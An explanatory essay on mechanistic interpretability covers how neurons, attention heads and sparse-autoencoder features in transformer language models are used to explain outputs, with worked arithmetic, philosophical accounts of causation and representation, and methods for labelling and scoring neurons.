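# Explaining Model Behaviour by Individual Neurons, Attention Heads and Features

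## Neurons, attention heads and features in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and calculates, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chat assistants write their answers by repeating this step. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which are set automatically by a training procedure that engineers choose. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained model produces its outputs by studying its internal workings. Many of its explanations name a single part, such as a neuron that fired, an attention head that copied a name, or a feature that was active. Neurons and attention heads are parts of the language model itself, while features, in the sense most common in this work, come from a second network.

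### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers taken from a lookup table. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that several of the studies below use, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately.

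Neither block replaces the vector. Each calculates a new one and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the resulting running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate. After layer L the stream at a given position is

h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(L) + MLP(L),

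where h(0) is the lookup vector and the other terms are the blocks' additions.

After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The logit is the dot product of the final vector with a vector stored for that token, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The stored vectors together make up the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

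Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a separate term for every block and, within the blocks, for every head and neuron. However, models rescale the vector before each block and before the unembedding. Most of this operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that depends on the input remains, so the split into terms is exact only for a given value of that factor.

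### What one neuron does

An MLP block consists of neurons, also called hidden units. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 per layer and 458,752 in total. In the older design, each neuron has one input vector and one output vector. It takes the dot product of its input vector with the residual stream and sets a negative result to zero (a function called ReLU). It then multiplies its output vector by the resulting number and adds the product to the stream.

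Llama and many other recent models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes the arithmetic for each neuron. Let x be the residual stream as the neuron receives it, g the neuron's gate vector, u its second input vector (the "up-projection") and w its output vector.

1. The neuron takes the dot product g · x, the gate value.
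2. It passes the gate value through the Swish function, Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.
3. It takes the dot product u · x, the up value.
4. It multiplies the two. The product, a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), is the neuron's activation.
5. It adds a × w to the residual stream.

Only the number a varies with the input. The output vector w is part of the model's weights and stays fixed, so we can find which tokens a neuron favours without running the model. As Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) explain in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, multiplying w by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores are the ones the neuron most strongly raises or lowers.

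As an example with invented numbers, suppose the stream has two entries, x = (2, 1), and a neuron in the last layer has g = (1, 1), u = (1, −1) and w = (0, 0.5). The gate value is 2 + 1 = 3, and Swish(3) is 2.86. The up value is 2 − 1 = 1. The activation is 2.86 × 1 = 2.86, and the neuron adds 2.86 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1.43) to the stream. If the unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "rain" and (1, −1) for "snow", the neuron raises the "rain" logit by 2 × 1.43 = 2.86 and lowers the "snow" logit by 1.43. This raises the "rain" logit by 4.29 relative to the "snow" logit, which multiplies the odds of "rain" over "snow" by about 73.

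Now change the input to x = (1, 2). The gate value is still 3, but the up value is −1, the activation is −2.86, and the same neuron pushes "rain" down and "snow" up. With ReLU this could not happen. (For a neuron in an earlier layer the sum gives only the direct effect on the logits, because later layers also take in what it added and respond to it.)

Gerstner and Schütze found the sign problem in neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. The neuron's output vector lies close to the unembedding vector for "again", while its gate and up vectors both point roughly the opposite way. Because these two input vectors are so similar, the gate and up values should usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. But when the researchers ran the model on some 20 million tokens, 67.7% of the neuron's activations combined a positive gate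 value with a negative up value, so the neuron was subtracting the "again" vector. In 17.34% of cases both values were negative, which makes the product positive. The strongest activations among these came where "again" fitted as the next word, such as after "once". A person who looked only at the neuron's largest activations overall would have missed these cases.

### What one attention head does

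Each attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their results to the residual stream. A head moves information to the current position in the text from earlier positions or from the current position itself. Elhage and colleagues show that which positions a head takes information from can be analysed separately from what information it takes.

Queries and keys determine which positions an attention head reads from. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a weight matrix to get a short vector called the query, and uses another matrix to get a key at every available position. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. With three positions and scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045,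 so the head reads almost entirely from the first. The full table of weights is called the attention pattern.

A head's value and output matrices determine what information it moves. The head computes a value vector from each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by the output matrix, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. A head copies names if these two matrices together turn the vector for a name into one that raises that name's logit.

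Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers without MLP blocks, use both halves of an attention head. Suppose a text contains "Katarina Novak" and later "Katarina" again, each name being one token. At "Novak", a head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to the residual stream. The induction head's query at the second "Katarina" matches the key that carries this information, so the head attends to "Novak" and copies it, raising the logit for "Novak". The induction head depends on the earlier head, and in these models induction heads appeared only where there were at least two attention layers.

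By the middle of a large model, the stream at a position holds a lot of information besides the token itself, so we can't conclude from a high attention weight on "Novak" alone that the head copied the surname.

### Privileged bases, polysemanticity and superposition

The reason to single out a neuron, rather than some other combination of the numbers in an MLP block, is that the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The result depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied, and in the model those axes are the neurons. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

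The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour, so none of its individual coordinates is special. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish an MLP block's activations, one number per neuron, from its output, which is already in the coordinates of the residual stream. Some earlier comparisons of neurons with features used the MLP output.

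A privileged basis gives a model an incentive to line up concepts with neurons. It does not guarantee that it will. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It can matter whether one looks at the inputs or at the output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects have nothing to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". (It does so through negative activations, so the vector it adds is −w.)

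The best-known explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. For example, two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but three concepts can each have a direction 120 degrees from the others. If one concept is present at strength 1, the dot product with its own direction is 1 and with each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If two concepts are present at strength 1, they interfere, and the dot product for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. With more dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, which reduces the interference. Since there are more directions than neurons, some neurons must take part in several concepts.

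A model can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model can predict that input's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower, even though nothing is in superposition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Cammarata, in *Neural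 Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects it as the explanation of the classic examples.

### Features from a second network

If concepts do lie along directions that cut across neurons, one needs a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Let x now be the vector of activations at some chosen place in the model, such as one MLP layer. The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder and a decoder:

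fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, a single number that is zero or positive. The encoder vector eᵢ and the offset cᵢ determine when the feature is active, the direction dᵢ is what it contributes to the reconstruction, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

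The second term penalises every active feature, so the trained autoencoder uses only a few, and a larger λ reduces the number further. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and examined the 4,096-feature dictionary most closely. Training does not assign meanings to the features. A person or another language model later gives a feature a label, such as "Korean text", after inspecting the passages on which it is most active.

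An SAE breaks up a state of the model. A transcoder imitates a step of its calculation: it takes what goes into an MLP block and learns to predict what comes out, again through a large set of sparse features:

z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in), h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out,

where h_in and h_out are the block's input and output, z is the list of feature activations and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A transcoder feature thus resembles a neuron in having something that sets it off and something that it writes. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and of all later ones.

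Neurons and attention heads are parts of the language model itself. They run every time the model runs, and anyone with the weights can locate them. An SAE feature is instead one of infinitely many directions in the model's activation space, picked out by a second model trained on the activations. The list of features therefore changes with the size of the dictionary and the random starting point of the training. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features reappear when the starting point changes. Reconstructions built from features are also inexact. When researchers replaced all the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstructions, the altered model's most probable next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts.

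Even so, similar features appear in separately trained models, which is evidence that they are not fictitious. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which favours a return to neurons, describes features as "a learned proxy".

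### Three sample explanations

Leaving aside for the moment what exactly such sentences assert, here is how they look in practice. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "Austin". Arora and colleagues traced the answer to a set of neurons, among them number 8079 in layer 23, which they place in a group called "say a capital". An explanation that names a neuron would run: *the model answered with a capital city because neuron 8079 in layer 23 was active.*

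For a head, the repeated name will serve: *the model wrote "Novak" after the second "Katarina" because an induction head attended to the first "Novak" and copied it.*

The Dallas question comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who put it to a different model and analysed the answer with a cross-layer transcoder. They sorted the transcoder's features into groups, one of which stood for Texas. Their kind of explanation names a feature: *the model answered "Austin" because a Texas feature was active.*

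## What it means to cite a component: its activation or the component itself

Researchers often shorten an explanation such as "because neuron 8079 was active" to "because of neuron 8079". The shorter version leaves it unclear which fact about the neuron is supposed to explain the answer.

Someone who cites a neuron to explain an answer may be making an activation claim, which is about one input. For example, on the Dallas question the neuron's activation had a certain value, and with another value the model would have been less likely to answer "Austin". They may instead be making a component claim, which is about what the neuron does on inputs in general because of its weights and connections. For example, its activation is large when a question calls for a capital city, and it then raises the logits of capitals. Or they may mean that the neuron represents something, such as the idea that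 a capital city comes next.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The Llama neuron that adds "John" does so after a question about a password-cracking tool and after one about the fourth Gospel. On the password question, the neuron's activation may have made "John" more likely. That doesn't show that the neuron represents password tools in general, and it is hard to name a single subject that it does represent.

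### Activations as causes

The argument for reading "because of neuron N" as a claim about the neuron's activation comes from the philosophy of causation. Interventionists such as the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl hold roughly that C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls the right kind of change "surgical", meaning that it may affect E only through C. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, because air pressure causes both. Giving patients a drug may speed their recovery through the placebo effect even if the drug is inert. That change isn't surgical, because it affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, so the recovery isn't evidence that the drug works.

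Researchers can meet this condition far more easily in a neural network than in a patient, because they can pause the calculation, overwrite one number and let the rest run. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) state the standard in a form that suits such experiments: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable stays fixed.

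On the interventionist account, causes are variables, which can take different values. A neuron's activation is a variable in the usual description of a model, but the neuron itself is not, since neuron 8079 of layer 23, for example, is there on every prompt. An interventionist will therefore take the neuron's name as shorthand for something like "because the neuron's activation was 2.86 rather than 0". Even in experiments that people describe as removing a neuron, the researcher usually sets its activation to zero and leaves its weights unchanged.

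There is also a simpler argument for citing activations: a trained model's weights are the same on every prompt, so they cannot by themselves explain why it answers two prompts differently. The difference must start in the prompts and pass through the activations.

Interventionists need not deny component claims, however. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that sets its value from the values of others. Its example is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ is set in the same way from A₃ and A₄, and the output C is set in the same way from B₁ and B₂. B₁, B₂ and C are therefore all 1 when all four inputs are 0.

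If we overwrite the value of B₂ with 0, C drops to 0. So C was 1 partly because B₂ was 1, which is an activation claim. If we instead replace B₂'s function with one that gives 1 only when A₃ and A₄ are both 1, B₂ and C also drop to 0 when all inputs are 0, but nothing changes when A₃ and A₄ are both 1. A claim about which function B₂ has is a component claim, and to establish it we need to look at several inputs or at the wiring. In a language model, a neuron's gate and up vectors determine this function. An interventionist can therefore make both kinds of claim, and the argument for citing activations is that values, unlike functions, differ between prompts.

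### Parts and what they do

Philosophers of biology have tended to start from the parts. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that much of science explains by describing mechanisms, and philosophers who agree are called mechanists. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich describe a mechanism as a set of entities whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up if something touches its head. A sensory neuron called ALML fires and passes a signal through other neurons to the muscles. Many other parts of the worm play no role in this response. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a mechanism and the parts that belong to it.

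In 2007 Craver proposed a test for it, mutual manipulability, which *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises: a part belongs to the mechanism if changing what the part does changes what the whole does, and the other way round. The philosophers Baumgartner and Casini objected that the second half is impossible. The firing of the neuron is a piece of the worm's turning, so nobody can change the turning independently of its pieces, as an ideal intervention requires. Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters don't act on the whole as such. They tap the worm's head, which is the input, and then measure the neuron and the backward movement. The revised test consists of three experiments. For neuron 8079 they would be:

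1. Ask the Dallas question with the neuron's activation held at zero, and see whether "Austin" becomes less probable.
2. Raise the activation on a prompt where the neuron is normally quiet, and see whether capital cities become more probable.
3. Ask the Dallas question without interfering, and see whether the neuron becomes active as the model answers.

The values in these experiments also have to match. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and stimulating ALML hard enough can kill it, but no amount of brushing will. Similarly, a neuron that makes the model mention capital cities only at fifty times its usual activation would not have passed, since no ordinary question raises its activation that high.

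Craver and colleagues treat the experiments as evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, but they hold that it belongs because it lies on the causal path from input to output. They disagree here with anyone who equates being a cause with making a difference. If a surgeon removes one of a patient's two kidneys, the other compensates and the concentration of the blood plasma doesn't change, even though the removed kidney had been helping to regulate it. Later layers of a language model can likewise compensate for a missing component, so if holding a neuron at zero doesn't change the output, we can't conclude that the neuron was doing nothing.

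Claims about components are useful in practice because they apply to inputs nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the picture as a phone. Highlighting the label shows which part of the image determined the classification, but it doesn't explain why the model relies on labels. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This let them explain the mistake and predict how the model would treat other labels.

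Mechanists, however, cite a part together with its activity. In the worm, they cite ALML's firing, and the closest equivalent in a language model is an activation. They also insist that a mechanism is always for something, so there is a mechanism for the worm's turning but not for the worm itself. A claim such as "neuron 8079 is important" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which behaviour the neuron is important for.

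### A neuron that never changes

A component that matters but whose activation never varies is a good test of both accounts. For example, a neuron in the last layer might have an activation of 2 on every input and a weight of 3 to the "rain" logit, so that it always adds 6 to that logit. On one prompt, the rest of the model gives "rain" a logit of 1 and "snow" a logit of 5. The neuron raises "rain" to 7, which puts it above "snow". On another prompt, the rest of the model gives "rain" 1 and "snow" 9. The neuron again raises "rain" to 7, but "snow" is still higher.

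If we set the activation to zero, the logit of "rain" falls by 6 on both prompts, which divides its odds against "snow" by about 400, and the model writes "snow" on both. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs changes nothing, because that average is 2 and the activation is already 2 on both prompts.

So the neuron matters a good deal. Without it the model would not have written "rain", and the two prompts would not even have got different answers. But its activation does not explain why one prompt got "rain" and the other "snow", since it was 2 both times. What differed was the logit of "snow", and an explanation of the contrast has to go through whatever activations raised it from 5 to 9. More generally, if a(x) is a neuron's activation on input x and v its weight to a logit, its direct contribution is a(x) × v, and its share in the difference between two inputs is

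(a(x₁) − a(x₂)) × v.

With a constant activation this is zero, however large v is. (In an earlier layer a constant neuron could also affect the output indirectly, by way of later components, but replacing its activation with the average would still change nothing.)

Whether the model wrote "rain" because the neuron's activation was 2 depends on which other value 2 is compared with. The model would not have written "rain" if the activation had been 0. But replacing the activation with its value on other prompts would have changed nothing, because it is 2 on those prompts as well. Anyone who makes an activation claim therefore needs to state the comparison value.

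Mechanists can count the constant neuron as a component. Craver and colleagues discuss the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns. The bicycle can't be pedalled without it, so it is part of the drive train. But the bracket doesn't change when someone pedals, and nobody can drive the bicycle by acting on it, as they can by turning the spindle. Craver and colleagues accept that their experiments miss such constant parts, and they offer the test only as a sufficient condition for being a component. Unlike the bracket, the neuron can be used to drive the behaviour, since a researcher can raise its activation to 4 and increase "rain" by another 6. But the neuron never reaches 4 by itself, so the matching condition excludes that experiment.

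Real models contain something close to this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few very large values in the residual stream, always in the same few coordinates and mostly at the first token or at punctuation. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the two largest averaged about 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, while a typical entry was around 0.2. Setting four of these values to zero at the layer where they first appear reduced the model's average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, about the level of guessing. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm.

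Strictly speaking, these are coordinates of the stream, not neurons. They are also less uniform than the invented example. In LLaMA2-7B, two of the four appear only if the text contains a full stop or a line break. Sun and colleagues trace the coordinates' effect to attention heads, which attend heavily to the tokens that carry them and so add much the same vector whatever the text is about. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes this to the rescaling before each block, which turns those tokens into nearly constant vectors.

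Not every model depends on such numbers. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that Owen and colleagues could suppress them in some models without harm. It also mentions research on last-layer dimensions that add a constant amount to the logits of frequent tokens, almost exactly as the imaginary neuron does for "rain".

The interventionist and the mechanist do not contradict each other here. Explaining why two prompts got different answers requires citing activations that differed. Explaining how the model can write "rain" at all, or what it will do on a new prompt, requires citing components. An activation claim also depends on a component claim, because the activation of 2 had its effect only through the weight of 3. People usually offer "because of neuron N" to explain a single output, so it is best to read it as an activation claim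 unless they indicate otherwise.

### What a feature can be cited for

Unlike a neuron, a feature has no weights of its own in the language model, and its activation is calculated only by the autoencoder or transcoder. Researchers can instead change how much of the feature's direction is present in the model's activations. The activation claim "because a Texas feature was active" therefore means that with less of this direction, the model would have been less likely to say "Austin". Researchers can test this much as they test a claim about a neuron.

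Whether a component's activation made a difference to the output depends on what we hold fixed when we change it. Geiger and colleagues show that one can describe the same system with different variables. In their circuit, we can replace B₁ and B₂ with two new variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is the same as B₁, which is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal. D₂ depends directly on all four inputs, and C copies its value. The new description loses no information, because we can work out B₁ and B₂ from D₁ and D₂. But changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed flips C, whereas changing D₁ while holding D₂ fixed does not, even though B₁ and D₁ have the same value on every input.

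Similarly, changing a feature while the other features stay the same may be a different intervention from changing it while some other set of directions stays the same. Geiger and colleagues state that a change of variables preserves the effects of interventions when it is one-to-one, meaning that each state in the old description corresponds to exactly one in the new. A sparse autoencoder does not meet this condition because its reconstructions are inexact. A result about a feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary the feature came from.

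Component claims are harder to make about features, because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors belong to the second network. We can still compare the feature's direction with the model's own weights, for example by taking its dot product with the unembedding vectors to see which tokens it raises, or with the gate vectors of later neurons to see which neurons it would tend to excite. These comparisons give facts about the model that hold across inputs, but the facts concern a direction that many neurons and heads may write along, not a part with its own function. A transcoder feature does have its own function, but inside the transcoder, so a component claim about it applies to the language model only to the extent that the transcoder is a good substitute for the MLP block.

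### Whether the part represents anything

The label "Texas" suggests that something in the model represents Texas. Part of the trouble is the word "feature". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of two incompatible uses from well-known interpretability papers. Sometimes features are inside the network, connected by weights, and sometimes they are properties of what the input depicts, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. With a map, the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

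Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the question of what a model represents, such as who its user is, from the question of which internal states represent it. The second question includes whether those states correspond to single neurons or to other directions in the model's activation space. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for any subspace of a model's representations. Whether a feature has a meaning, and what that meaning is, must then be established with further evidence.

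Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* considers what that evidence would be, starting with an example of a model's mistake. Suppose BERT, an early transformer from Google, has had extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To assess this suggestion, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent parts of speech.

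Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about the property, which researchers commonly check with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. The model must use this information for its task, so removing only this information from the activations should make the model perform worse. It must also be possible for the activations to misrepresent an input. If we edit them to indicate "verb" for a noun, the rest of the model should treat the noun as a verb. The pattern covers all the inputs of a task, so a claim about representation, like a component claim, needs evidence from more than one input.

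A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. An example from Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, shows why misrepresentation is added. A person wearing glasses that flip the image receives as much information about where things are as anyone else, but still reaches to the wrong side. We can't tell from the amount of information that this person's visual system has the positions wrong.

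Baker and colleagues find that researchers in different fields mean different things by "representation". In the most permissive usage, any internal state that varies with the input represents it. Stricter usages also require that the information be usable, or that the system actually use it. Even the most permissive usage excludes a constant, so the neuron with a constant activation of 2 represents nothing about its inputs, although the model needs it to write "rain" on those prompts.

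*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects one of these conditions, the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure, so a list of criteria for identifying representations can omit it. It also objects that Harding's verdicts hold only relative to a task. Evidence that a pattern represents parts of speech when a model judges grammar doesn't establish that it does so when the model translates, so talk of representation loses much of the generality that made it attractive. This is a real drawback, but a researcher who has tested a neuron on one kind of prompt has little evidence about other kinds, and a verdict tied to a task at least makes that limit explicit.

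### Real parts and rival decompositions

A feature that passes all these tests may still be a convenient description and not a real part of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations in this field must be "ontic", meaning that they refer to real entities and not only to idealisations that help people predict what a model will do. They think the variables that matter are generally not neurons, and that researchers have to posit and discover them, as physicists did subatomic particles.

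Their test for an explanation is whether its intermediate values closely match the model's own at each layer. Matching the model's output is not enough, because two programs can sort the same list by different methods.

The requirement excludes less than one might expect, because every direction in activation space, even one picked at random, has a definite value on every input. A direction can therefore be real without deserving the label "Texas". Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that theory influences which directions researchers choose. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that the model's concepts are sparse and lie along straight lines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that how precise an explanation should be depends on what people want it for, but they still think there is one ideal explanation in the model for researchers to approach.

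Williams and colleagues deny this, or at least deny that a network has "One True Decomposition". Sparse autoencoders produce fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones depending on the experimenter's settings, and no principle determines which set is correct, which is a defect of the method if we assume that one set must be. Biologists, however, study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. Interpretability researchers could likewise judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and control a network for the purpose at hand.

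This pluralism is easier to accept for descriptions at different levels than for competing descriptions at the same level. Organs consist of cells, so facts about the two fit together. The B and D variables of the small circuit are not related in this way, and using them led to different conclusions about whether changing the same value would flip the output. A pluralist can reply that both conclusions were correct because they concerned different interventions. That seems right, but it means that a claim about a feature has no definite truth value until we know which decomposition the claim belongs to.

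### Matching the claim to the evidence

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Association concerns which things occur together, intervention concerns what happens if we change something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung cannot by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, in which a model declines to carry out a harmful request.

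| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | One can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the model represents refusal here, or computes it here |
| Intervention | Does overwriting these activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits at this place change refusal under the conditions of the test | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) |
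| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change in its activations would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

Let h be the activations and y the outcome. The associational question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). The interventional question is whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), where "do" means that the researcher sets h to the value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run. The answers can differ. For example, an earlier layer may encode that a request is harmful and separately cause both the activations and the refusal, in which case the activations would predict refusal without contributing to it.

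The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to overlook. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, but only 40 when we hold a neuron at zero. It could be that 20 refusals turned into compliance and nothing else changed, or that 40 refusals turned into compliance while the model refused 20 requests it had previously complied with. The average effect is the same in both cases, so it doesn't tell us whether the neuron's activation was behind the refusal of any given request.

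An activation claim about one output is a counterfactual of this kind. If the edit can be specified exactly, a researcher can test the claim by running the same prompt with and without the edit and comparing the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that measurements in a neural network are exact and experiments perfectly repeatable. Joshi and colleagues warn that such claims remain largely unverifiable, which seems too pessimistic for edits of this sort. The warning does apply to edits that nobody has run, and to counterfactuals in terms of concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had not taken the request for a joke. Testing that requires first knowing which activations amount to taking something for a joke.

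A claim about a component itself needs evidence from interventions over a range of prompts, or an argument from the weights, and it is only as general as the range covered. A claim about what is represented needs evidence of at least both association and the effects of intervention, since a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

Joshi and colleagues find that people often claim more than common methods can show. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well provides a sparse description of them, but people take its features to be the model's own unique set of concepts. This description is associational evidence. A label that correctly predicts when a feature will be active on new text is also associational evidence, and doesn't establish what the feature does in the model. Such labels can score well even on random structure. If a researcher ablates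 a circuit (a small set of connected components) and the behaviour changes, the change is an effect of that ablation on those prompts. A different set of components might have passed the same test.

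## Evidence from recorded activations

The easiest way to study a neuron is to run the model on a lot of text and record when the neuron is active, without changing the model. In Pearl's terms, this gives associational evidence. Most labels for neurons and features come from such recordings, and attention patterns are recordings too.

Researchers first run the model on a large collection of texts and keep the passages on which the neuron or feature was most active. A person, or now usually another language model, then writes a label describing what the passages have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the example of passages about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and a rewarding career, labelled "Personal experiences or opinions". Researchers then score the label by testing how well a person or model given only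 the label can predict when the neuron or feature will be active.

### Predicting activations from a label

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model the company had released in 2019, and to test those labels. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron was most active, along with the neuron's activations. GPT-4 then wrote a short label. In a separate step, GPT-4 acted as a simulator, using only the label and a text to predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.

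The score is the correlation between the true and the simulated activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here a is the true activation at a token, s is the simulated one, ā and s̄ are their averages, and the sums run over every token in the scoring texts. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8 and 8 because the label is too broad, the score is about 0.58. The score depends only on the pattern of ups and downs, so a simulator that predicts half of every true value still scores 1.

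Bills and colleagues also devised a more expensive score, which takes the model's output into account:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's output probabilities when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's activations. D(mean) is the average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the mean does. The team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Even a perfect ablation score would show only that the label predicts the neuron's activations well enough to preserve the output, not what the neuron does to the output.

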